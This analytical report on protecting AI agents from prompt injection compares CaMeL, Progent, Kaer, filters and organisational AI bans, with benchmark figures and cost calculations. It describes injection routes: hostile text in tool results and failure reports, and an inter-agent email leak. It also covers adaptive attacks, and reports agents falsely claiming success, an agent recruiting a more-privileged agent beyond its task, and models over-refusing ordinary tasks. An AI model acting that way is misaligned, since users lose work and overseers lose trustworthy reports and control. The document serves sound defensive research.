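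Those statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the rule first, and the original requests had left it out. Wang and colleagues suggest that software could look for ambiguities in a request before the agent starts, and ask about them while the user is still thinking about the task. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many such questions users would face, and too many would bring the fatigue back.

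Some approval prompts during the work would remain. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, although its testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven. The advice is reasonable if such requests are rare and show what the action will do, because people then have a reason to read them and the facts to judge them. High stakes alone don't seem to make people careful. The 65 developers in the survey who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action.

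## What protection costs in finished work, and whether better models remove the need

Structural limits, filters and training can protect an agent's user without asking for approval each time, but they also stop some legitimate work. Estimates of this loss since 2024, mostly from simulated tasks, range from about 7 to more than 40 percentage points of task completion. Newer models follow far fewer planted instructions than older ones did, so some people hope that models will soon resist attacks well enough on their own for deployers to remove the limits and avoid the loss.

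### How researchers measure the trade-off

Many of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. The agent gets tools and 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The researchers also hid attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, in emails, files and web pages that the agent would read. Each of the 629 security cases pairs one task with one attacker goal. After a run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and what changed in the simulated accounts. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

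They report three measures. An agent that refuses every request shows why the last one means little alone.

| Measure | What it counts | Score of an agent that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion rate | Tasks finished with no attack present | 0%, the worst possible |
| Completion rate under attack | Security cases in which the agent finishes the user's task and does nothing harmful | 0%, the worst possible |
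| Attack success rate | Security cases in which the attacker's goal is met | 0%, the best possible |

Real models sometimes behave a little like that agent. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo under the standard instructions, but it often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Putting off an unclear payment may be sensible, but it isn't the same as recognising an attack.

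Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack present. They suspect the model associated the benchmark with attacks. The 52 refusals are hard to reconcile with the 69 percent of tasks that Fable 5 finished in their unprotected runs, unless the count covers several configurations.

Weak models can also look safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to attack, because weak models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete them. Khan, AlKhanbashi and Mohamed tested four injection defences on several leading models in a 2026 replication study. For a similar reason, they caution that researchers should report whether the attacker's goal was achievable at all. For example, an agent without a payment tool cannot send the attacker money, even if it follows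 the injected instructions.

An attack can also do harm without reaching its goal. On the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4 percent of runs, less than half the average for the models tested. But the model's completion rate fell from 75.0 percent to 52.6 percent under attack, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work.

### What CaMeL gives up

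The best-known figure for how much structural protection reduces the number of tasks an agent finishes comes from CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program before it reads any outside data. The revised CaMeL paper reports that the system finished 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent, a seven-point loss that many deployers would accept.

Later tests by other groups found much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran three protected systems on the same 97 tasks and 629 security cases. One of them, Progent, checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use.

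| System | Tasks finished, no attack | Cases finished under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0 of 629 |
| Progent | 60.8% | 53.6% | 24 of 629 |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 56.6% | 4 of 629 |

The paper's purpose is to present SecureClaw, and its researchers had to adapt the other two systems to their setup, so CaMeL may have done worse than it would have if its own designers had set it up. Still, the gap between 77 and 30 percent is large enough to take seriously.

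Preparation may be part of the explanation. An ordinary agent calls a tool, reads the result and works out its format. CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle the result before the tool returns it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of every tool's output, as CaMeL's designers had done. This is done once for each set of tools, but a deployer who skips it will get a much less useful agent.

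Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL finishes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when it checks its policies before each tool call. Peters-Gill and colleagues left these policies off, so their estimates cover only the fixed program.

Those estimates come from 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL but not without it needed a step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result, and a fixed program can't add steps at that point.

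Some failures were harder to notice. A specialist agent that had no data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a nearby machine or period. The main agent's program, written in advance, continued with the substituted data. The resulting wrong answer may be worse for the user than a refusal.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. In their example, one agent fetches job applicants' details from a database in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The main agent pastes a summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it obeys the hidden instruction and emails the applicants' details to the attacker. The remedy is to pass outside data through a separate channel that the next agent's planning model cannot read. This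 stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded. It reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point with the two strongest models.

Stricter checking doesn't always reduce finished work. Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. CaMeL labels the marker secret only if it changes. If the balance is high, the marker stays public, and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is high. Their own system closes the gap, and a proof checker has verified its guarantees. With enforcement always on, it finished about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Banking is one of AgentDojo's four areas, but the result suggests that CaMeL's protection reduces finished work partly because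 of how CaMeL is implemented.

Protection also takes extra computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. For agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, Foerster and colleagues measured 1.88 times as many tokens in total with CaMeL and 29.6 times as many with FIDES, the related Microsoft design. Their 17 tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. Adding checks against fake buttons raised CaMeL's cost to between $11.57 and $18.37. The protected agents had up to five attempts at each task, which may account for part of the increase.

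### Separation of duties

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a simpler structure that controls actions without tracking where data came from. It follows the accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a payment. One component drafts an action, a gate made of ordinary code approves or rejects it, another component carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and works only once, so an attacker cannot swap the file afterwards or reuse the approval.

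Jing tried 117 disguised versions of forbidden commands, such as a protected file's path written in an unusual way. With no protection, 98.3 percent got through. A gate that matched text reduced that to 43.6 percent, the full design to 30.8 percent, and the full design inside an operating-system sandbox to 7.7 percent. Much of the final protection therefore came from the sandbox, an old and widely available tool.

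The protected system refused six of 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1 percent. Jing traces these refusals to a mismatch between the gate's list and the sandbox's, since the gate permitted work in certain folders where the sandbox did not allow changes. Used alone, the gate refused no harmless tasks. Making the lists agree should recover some of the lost work, although a few of the refused tasks would have written to protected areas.

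The 7.7 percent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that could properly test it, 5 (7.6 percent) had an effect, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted. In one case, the real sandbox let the agent delete a file on a different drive. The close match between the two rates is partly luck. All the tests ran on a single Windows machine.

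### Kaer and plans that have to change

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tasks that a fixed plan handles worst. In its setup, a planning model divides a job among specialised agents and revises the plan when one of them fails. A malicious agent can exploit this by putting instructions in its failure report. Kaer limits a failed agent's report to a reason from a fixed list, such as "access denied" or "information not found". Ordinary code then checks that the revised plan gives no agent more access than the user allowed.

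The researchers wrote 14 tasks, each with an unexpected obstacle, and ran each one five times. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no such protection, and with ControlValve, which derives its rules from the request before work starts. They also tested a version of Kaer that let agents explain failures in their own words.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: tasks finished | GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks blocked | GPT-5.6 Terra: tasks finished | GPT-5.6 Terra: attacks blocked |
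|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% | 34.3% | 80.4% |
| Kaer, free-text reports | 74.3% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 76.3% |
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% | 65.7% | 88.0% |

Kaer did better than the earlier defence on both measures with both models, but with GPT-5.6 Sol its task completion rate was 27 percentage points lower than the unprotected system's. That gap overstates the loss in ordinary work, because Mallick and colleagues chose only tasks where the first plan would probably fail.

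Kaer finished the same eight tasks with both models and seldom finished the other six. One of those six required a company's quarterly revenue, which appeared only on a web page for investors. In tasks like this, an agent may find where the missing data is, but the fixed list gives it no way to pass the location to the planner. Free-text reports can carry the location, but also an attacker's instructions.

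In most of the attacks that still worked, the malicious agent avoided the failure report by claiming success and hid its instructions in the finished work, which the next agent read. Mallick and colleagues added a model that checks each result and can reject it only by choosing from the same list. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the check raised the share of these attacks blocked from 86.6 to 96.8 percent and left task completion about the same. The weaker model deepseek-v4-pro gained more from the check, because its agents often reported success when they had done the work wrong. Without the check, Kaer finished only 41.4 percent of tasks with that model, compared with 84.3 percent for Magentic-One.

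### Whether the cost is falling

CaMeL's seven-point loss in completed tasks and Kaer's 27-point loss aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful, but their results differ on whether better models reduce the loss. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models and 21.6 points across all five, so the stronger models handled its restrictions better. But when Mallick and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Terra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the unprotected system's completion rate rose from 78.6 to 91.4 percent while Kaer's stayed at about 65 percent. The loss from protection roughly doubled because the protected system couldn't use the better model's abilities.

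These results are compatible. A better model helps with CaMeL because it writes better programs and anticipates more of the branches a task might need, but it still cannot use information that the protection withholds. So the loss in finished work should keep shrinking for tasks that a good planner could map out in advance, but persist for tasks in which the agent's next step has to depend on something it reads.

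Tasks that leave the most for the agent to decide are also the most dangerous. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left open. In the banking tasks, attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the most open, and 13.9 percent when the request specified everything. A user who writes "do whatever this letter asks" gives the letter's author control of the agent, so no design can fully protect that user and still carry out the request.

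### What filters cost

A filter is usually a model that scans incoming text for injections before the agent reads it. Filters are easier to install than a new architecture, but they can stop just as much work. When *AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, it added very little protection. The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time without a filter. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but task completion fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. New attacks adapted to the filter then succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, more often than the fixed attack had without a filter.

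Other filters do far better. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) wrote new injection cases and tried several defences on them.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | not given |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove injections | 7.5% | 90% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The two filters stopped the same share of attacks, but the agent finished more than twice as much work with one as with the other. A buyer who compared only attack success rates would miss this difference. The rates all differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 cases, so the gap between CaMeL and the filters may be only two attacks, but the gap in finished work is much too large to be chance.

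Kim, Wallis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Armor* that filters that clean all incoming text slow the agent and degrade its work even when nobody is attacking. They instead look for moments when the user's request no longer explains what the agent is about to do, a sign that something the agent read is controlling its actions.

Makers often report the share of harmless actions that a filter or reviewer blocks, which can understate how often it disrupts a task. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode's reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If a task involves 50 harmless actions that are each checked, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18 percent. With a 2 percent error rate, it would be about 64 percent. A block causes only a short delay if the agent can find another route, but an agent that stops at the first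 block won't finish the task.

### Whether trained models can do without the limits

Training models to resist injections has greatly improved their results on fixed tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, released in 2025, 1.5 percent of the time against Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. If the two low rates held in real use, much of the case for structural protection against injections would disappear, along with the reason to accept fewer finished tasks.

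Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score that way. The attacks in AgentDojo have been public since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train against them. The recent model tested in *The Devil is in the Context* resisted all the older cases but obeyed 17.5 percent of the new ones. SecAlign 70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections, did no better on the new cases.

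An attacker who studies the defence succeeds even more often. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues adapted their attacks to eight defences and got past each one more than half the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the same thing happened years earlier with image-recognition models, when attackers repeatedly evaded defences built into the model.

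Even an attacker who doesn't adapt can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1.5 percent per attempt, a hundred emails would give the attacker a 78 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one message tends to resist similar ones. In Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, attacks worked about 5 percent of the time on the first try, 34 percent within ten tries and 63 percent within a hundred. Independent attempts would have reached 99 percent, but 63 percent is still far from safe. Newer models probably do better on the same test, but a low success rate for single attempts would not be enough to show it.

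In August 2026 a researcher reported that attacks on Claude Code's auto mode succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time. Weeks earlier, the success rate on a fixed browser test had been 0 percent, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

Instructions written by the deployer are weaker than training. Jing told three recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to require approval before any dangerous operation and then showed them disguised commands. Between 90 and 100 percent of those commands got through. These figures overstate the danger when a person is available, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. The models were also inconsistent. When Jing repeated each case five times with randomness set to zero, a model gave the same answer every time in only about 50 to 70 percent of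 cases.

Structural protection has held up better so far, though there is less evidence for it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and attacks adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. But task completion fell from about 45 to 26 percent. The paper also notes that it tested only one kind of adapted attack, and no attacks that used only tools the rules already allowed.

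Better models therefore reduce the number of attacks the structure has to stop, and a deployer with little to lose may reasonably rely on them. But a determined attacker can still get past them by trying more often or learning how the defence works.

### When a restriction pays for itself

A deployer can compare the two sides with a calculation like Herley's. A restriction is worth having when

attack frequency × reduction in attack success × loss per attack > share of tasks lost × value per task

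Suppose a restriction prevents a system from completing 7 percent of its tasks, as CaMeL did in its designers' test, and each task is worth $5. The restriction then loses an average of 35 cents of work per task. If one task in 10,000 is attacked and the restriction lowers attack success by 20 percentage points, it prevents an average of one successful attack per 50,000 tasks. The lost work over those tasks is worth $17,500, so the restriction is worthwhile only if a successful attack would cost more than that. If one task in 100 is attacked, the threshold falls to $175.

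The table repeats the calculation with measured results, keeping the value of $5 a task.

| Protection | Tasks lost (points) | Fall in attack success (points) | Break-even loss, one attack per 10,000 tasks | Break-even loss, one attack per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 7 | 20 | $17,500 | $175 |
| Kaer with GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.1 | 57.3 | about $23,600 | about $236 |
| Progent with Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 21.6 | about $44,000 | about $440 |
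| CaMeL with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13.4 | 0.75 | about $893,000 | about $8,900 |

The last row is only a rough guide because it combines two of Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmarks, but it contains the best argument for relaxing the limits. The strongest models lose less work under CaMeL than the others do, but they also gain far less protection, because they already resist nearly every attack in the test. This argument depends on the test's fixed attacks being representative. If attackers who adapt would succeed 10 percent of the time without CaMeL, and CaMeL stopped them all, the break-even loss at one attack per 10,000 tasks would fall from $893,000 to $67,000.

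The cost of extra computation also belongs on the right side. Foerster and colleagues' figure for CaMeL is about 32 cents a task. Adding that to the 35 cents in the first example nearly doubles the break-even loss, to about $33,000.

Deployers can measure what share of tasks fail because of a restriction by running the same tasks with and without it. They can usually estimate what a task is worth, but the loss depends on how the task fails. An employee can do the task by hand if the agent stops and reports the failure, but if the agent silently uses the wrong month's data, the mistake may cost much more than the task was worth.

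Nobody knows the other inputs well. Failed injections often leave no trace, so deployers cannot count how many of their tasks are attacked. The frequency of attacks also depends on the defences, because if injections work on most agents, attackers will send more of them. Estimates of how much defences reduce attack success come from benchmarks, and the results above show how much those estimates can change when someone writes new attacks. The loss per attack is hardest to estimate, since most incidents are probably minor but a few could ruin a company, and an average over a handful of known cases does not reliably measure the risk of those few.

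A rough estimate of the attack rate is often enough, because the possible loss varies so much between agents. With the first example's figures, restricting an agent that could do at most $50 of damage would be justified only if more than one task in 29 met an attack. For an agent that could misdirect a $100,000 payment, the threshold would be one task in 57,000.

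## Whether restrictions inside organisations reduce risk or move it

An organisation that uses AI tools can add its own restrictions to those set by the maker. It can ban a tool, limit who uses it and with which data, supervise its use, or let staff use it freely. Many security managers argue that strict rules backfire, because staff who can't use a tool openly will use one the organisation can't see. A ban would then move the risk rather than reduce it, and might increase it. Unsanctioned use, often called shadow AI, is certainly common, but it is much less clear that strict rules cause it.

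### The case against refusing

In *Zero risk isn't the job* (July 2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues that refusing requests to use agents leads employees to use them without approval, which leaves the company with no records and usually no off switch. He also argues that approving requests without controls leads to incidents, and that the first serious one will set back the company's AI programme. He offers no data for either claim. Anthropic sells agents, and the article recommends features of its products, so his advice to find a safe way to say yes also suits the company commercially.

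Later in the article he gives a slightly different cause, that people go around security because the approved route is slow. If so, a company could reduce hidden use by deciding faster, without becoming more permissive. A company that refuses some requests within a day could have less hidden use than one that approves everything after two months.

Clinton's team asks four questions about each proposed use. What does the agent read that an attacker could have written or altered? What can it do, and under whose identity? If it went wrong, how far could the damage spread and how severe could it be? Can the security team see its actions and distinguish them from the user's? The company then applies least privilege, starts with a small group, watches the records and expands access.

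Clinton's main example is an agent that helps Anthropic respond to security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report afterwards, but it couldn't edit or delete anything. He judged that the worst outcome would be some mildly sensitive log lines in a channel that was already restricted. In November 2025 Anthropic gave the agent a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person arrived, and on its own initiative it asked another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

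Clinton concludes that companies should limit what an agent can reach instead of relying on what today's model seems able to do. The example supports that, because the limits held when the agent's behaviour changed. But it also weakens his first question, because he writes that an agent which reads nothing from outsiders carries almost no agent-specific risk and that companies should move quickly on it. He had put this agent in that category, yet it went beyond its task by recruiting another agent with more access. His classification of the agent is also doubtful, since logs of a public service often record text from outsiders, such as the web addresses they request, and an attacker may be able to write in them.

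### What the surveys compare

Surveys consistently find a lot of hidden AI use at work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58 percent of employees regularly used AI at work and 44 percent admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling technical incidents, reports that 66 percent of 1,250 office professionals at large companies had used AI tools they believed were not permitted. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

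These totals combine strict employers with permissive ones, so they can't show that bans cause hidden use. A survey would have to compare the two groups to show that.

Section, a training company, found in *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company* that 43 percent of knowledge workers regularly used AI where their employer banned it, compared with 64 percent where the employer had no stated policy. It concludes that banning AI "doesn't work", but in its own figures use was a third lower under a ban. Use under a ban is hidden, and use without a policy is unsupervised too. A ban would therefore lower the total risk unless each remaining user was about one and a half times as risky as a user without a policy.

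The real effect of a ban may be smaller than a third. Bans are common in industries that handle sensitive information, such as healthcare and finance, where staff may be more careful even without a ban. People who break a ban also have more reason to deny it, even in a survey.

A larger and more careful Danish survey offers less direct evidence. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. Only about 6 percent said their employer prohibited chatbots. Among workers whose employer neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a tool or training, 41 percent had used them for work. Some of these employers prohibited chatbots, while others allowed them or had no policy, so the figure shows that many workers start without help, but not that they defy bans. Their earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers, *The unequal adoption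 of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), found that employer restrictions often held back people who thought ChatGPT could make them more productive, so at least some rules reduce use.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of Middlebury College in the United States, found that 52.5 percent of students would be likely to use AI if they could use it freely, and 13.3 percent if the college banned it. Each student rated every policy in the same question, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The only randomised evidence comes from an experiment cited in the paper, in which Carvajal and colleagues assigned each student one policy at random. A ban lowered intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 points among women. Both studies measured students' stated intentions, and an employee with a deadline may act differently.

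Some people respond to restrictions by moving to tools their employer can't see. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked at companies that disallowed generative AI, and some of them admitted using it secretly. Three participants kept it on personal laptops. One described choosing between secret use and "being slower", and another, who manages some colleagues, had ignored unauthorised use by others. A ban may disadvantage these professionals more than most of their colleagues, so they may also be more likely to break it. Eight people are too few to estimate how often bans lead to secret use.

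### What network records add

Approved AI tools seem to be replacing hidden ones. Netskope, a security company, records the traffic on its customers' networks, so its figures don't depend on what people admit. Over 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 percent, and the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25 to 62 percent.

However, the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. By rough arithmetic on these averages, an organisation that started with 100 AI users had 78 on personal accounts, and a year later it had 141 out of 300 (47 percent). The number of people on personal accounts rose by about 80 percent even though their share fell. An organisation that tracked only the share would think its problem was shrinking.

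Netskope also says that blocking unwanted apps has been "very effective". The number of AI apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the average organisation went from using six to using eight. But most of the new apps might have found few users even without blocking. More importantly, records of company traffic don't show when an employee responds to a block by retyping a document into a phone.

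Bans probably reduce AI use substantially but leave a sizeable group of hidden users. Whether an organisation ends up safer depends on how much riskier those users are, and the evidence on that is thin. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of critical infrastructure, reports that unsanctioned applications often stay in use for long periods and are increasingly linked to leaks of sensitive data. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an IBM study in which organisations with a lot of unsanctioned AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. But such organisations may have generally weaker security, which would make any breach more expensive.

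### How five organisations changed their rules

| Organisation | First rule | Reason | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | May 2023: no generative AI on company devices or networks | Staff had put sensitive source code into a public chatbot | In November 2023 it introduced Gauss, its own model, for staff to use |
| US House of Representatives | March 2024: no Microsoft Copilot on House devices | Copilot might send House data to cloud services the House had not approved | In September 2025 it announced a Copilot pilot with stronger legal and data protections |
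| European Parliament | February 2026: built-in AI features switched off on work devices | Some features sent data to outside cloud services, and technical staff couldn't guarantee its security | The features were to stay off until staff had established what data they shared |
| Valere, a software company | January 2026: no OpenClaw | The agent could reach clients' data through a developer's computer | About a week later, a research team could test it on an old computer |
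| Nuro, the self-driving company | Late 2025: Claude Code allowed, but not with its permission checks off | Security and legal staff thought skipping the checks was too dangerous | In 2026 engineers moved to an automatic reviewer, with the worst commands always blocked |

Samsung, the House and the Parliament objected to where the data went, and none of them ruled out AI altogether. Samsung and the House used bans to gain time until they had a version whose data handling they could control, which took Samsung about six months and the House about eighteen. Meanwhile, staff still had the work they had wanted the tools for. Samsung also asked employees not to enter company information into chatbots on their personal devices, but it could not enforce that.

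OpenClaw posed a different problem because an agent that runs commands on a laptop can damage files and use credentials as well as leak text. Wired reported in February 2026 that several companies had barred it, and that a Meta executive had told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Valere avoided most of the danger by using an old computer, since an agent can leak or destroy little on a machine with no client data. A separate computer would not have helped Samsung, whose engineers wanted the chatbot to work on the confidential code itself.

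Nuro loosened its rule in steps. Vorwerck reports that engineers hated approving each action, so one of them, Kai Zhou, began building a substitute for manual approval. A small model approved routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode. An employer can learn which part of a rule is causing trouble from a workaround built in the open, but not from one built in secret.

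None of these organisations has published a count of hidden use before and after its ban, so their histories show how managers responded to a risk but not whether the bans moved it elsewhere.

### What the alternatives to a ban cost

The usual advice is to give staff an approved tool to use instead. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* argues that blocking AI without an alternative forces employees to choose between following a security policy and meeting a deadline. Employers have to pay for the licence, and an approved tool also increases total AI use. In the Danish survey, 93 percent of workers had used chatbots where employers combined encouragement, a tool and training. Brookings' *Mind the gap* likewise finds that use in the United States and Europe is strongly associated with employers encouraging AI and providing it. More use means more company data passes through AI systems, even if a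 contract now protects it.

Staff also have to know that the tool exists. Only 10 percent of the Middlebury students knew that their college gave them free access to Microsoft Copilot. And the tool has to be good enough. Netskope found that the share of AI users who switched between personal and managed accounts rose from 4 to 9 percent, and it attributes the rise to approved tools that lack the convenience or features people want.

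A questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) lists limits that employers set on ChatGPT, such as allowing it only in certain departments, only after training, or only with documents up to a given level of confidentiality. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025) found that companies in industries such as cars and aviation let staff use chatbots for emails but not for code.

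These rules keep much of the benefit, but somebody has to classify the documents, and each employee has to apply the classification while in a hurry. A rule against pasting source code would have protected Samsung only if its engineers had obeyed it or software had enforced it. Enforcement is easier with agents, because an administrator can decide which systems the agent connects to. Clinton also recommends removing individual actions, such as taking "delete" off the agent's list of tools if a company fears losing its database. He warns, though, that an agent with a browser or a command line may find another way to delete it.

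Anthropic's rule is that the environment an agent runs in should never hold a credential worth stealing. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs remote sessions in a temporary sandbox. When the agent calls a connected service, a program outside the sandbox adds the real credential, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy it. Clinton says that this kind of separation, together with human review, is the main reason Anthropic can let an internal agent write more than half of the code its staff submit. The arrangement takes a lot of engineering, which a small company would have to buy from a vendor. A cheaper option is a spare computer with nothing on it, which suits experiments but not work that needs real files.

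**Staged access.** The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence grows. This is a little more permissive than the six-agency advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Garner Health instead gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, told Vorwerck that this would have been very dangerous without records of what the agents did and fairly standard ways of working. Staged access makes most staff wait, and the keenest are probably the most likely to go around the rule, so it may be wise to put them in the first group.

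**Exceptions that expire.** An exception lets a named person use a restricted tool for a stated task. Without an end date, it can outlast the task, as saved approvals do in coding agents. Valere gave its researchers 60 days to make OpenClaw safe, and would give up on it if they could not. Expiry dates create work, and a reviewer with fifty renewals to process may approve them all without much thought. Someone whose exception lapses mid-project could also switch to a personal account. An exception for an agent should also lapse when the agent's model or tools change, as should trust in the agent's track record.

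Logs let an organisation investigate incidents and see which blocks prevent real work, but they also contain whatever employees type. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* describes companies that kept prompts in case they needed them but didn't actively check them. Staff who know that their employer can read their questions may take the embarrassing ones to a private account, so logging can itself displace a small amount of use. An approved tool may also not provide complete records. Clinton acknowledged that Claude Cowork could send administrators a stream of the agent's actions, but that Anthropic's formal audit logs didn't include those actions in July 2026.

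### Telling whether a rule is too tight or too loose

A count of blocked actions is easy to misread because it includes both correct and mistaken blocks. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode had blocked at least one action in roughly 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at the 0.4 percent rate of wrongful blocks in Anthropic's tests, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, would also have about a 10 percent chance of a block. Gusto's figure could therefore reflect only mistakes, only real dangers, or any mixture of the two.

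The security team has to find out what happened after each block. If the agent finished the job another way, the rule did little harm. If people repeatedly overrule blocks on the same action and nothing goes wrong, the rule is probably too strict. The same is true if managers grant nearly every request for an exception, because the requests then add delay but rarely change the outcome. An abandoned task is the worst result and the hardest to detect, because the log just stops.

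Inactivity is often a sign that a rule is too loose. If an agent hasn't used a permission for three months, for example, the company can remove that permission with little loss. Few or no recorded violations, however, may mean only that a company can't detect them. Netskope found an average of 223 AI-related data violations a month per organisation, but it also found that half of organisations had no enforceable data policies for AI apps. A rule can also be too tight for one team and too loose for another, which a company-wide average would hide.

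Use of unapproved tools doesn't appear in the logs of approved ones, so the organisation has to ask employees about it in a way that lets them answer honestly without risk. In a method called randomised response, each employee privately tosses a coin. On heads they answer "yes" whatever the truth. On tails they say truthfully whether they used an unapproved tool in the past month. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was due to the coin, but about half of all employees will have tossed heads. If a share y of the answers are "yes", the share of employees who used an unapproved tool is therefore about 2y − 1. With 400 answers, 70 percent of them "yes", the estimate is 40 percent, give or take nine points. The coin tosses protect privacy but widen the margin of error, and a small firm may find it too wide for the estimate to be useful.

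An organisation could then test for displacement by introducing a new rule in some departments before others, in random order, and asking the question in all of them before and after. Suppose, for every 100 people, the rule reduces the number using the approved tool by 30 and increases the number of hidden users by six. The rule has displaced some use, but it has increased the total risk only if a hidden user is more than five times as risky as a supervised one.
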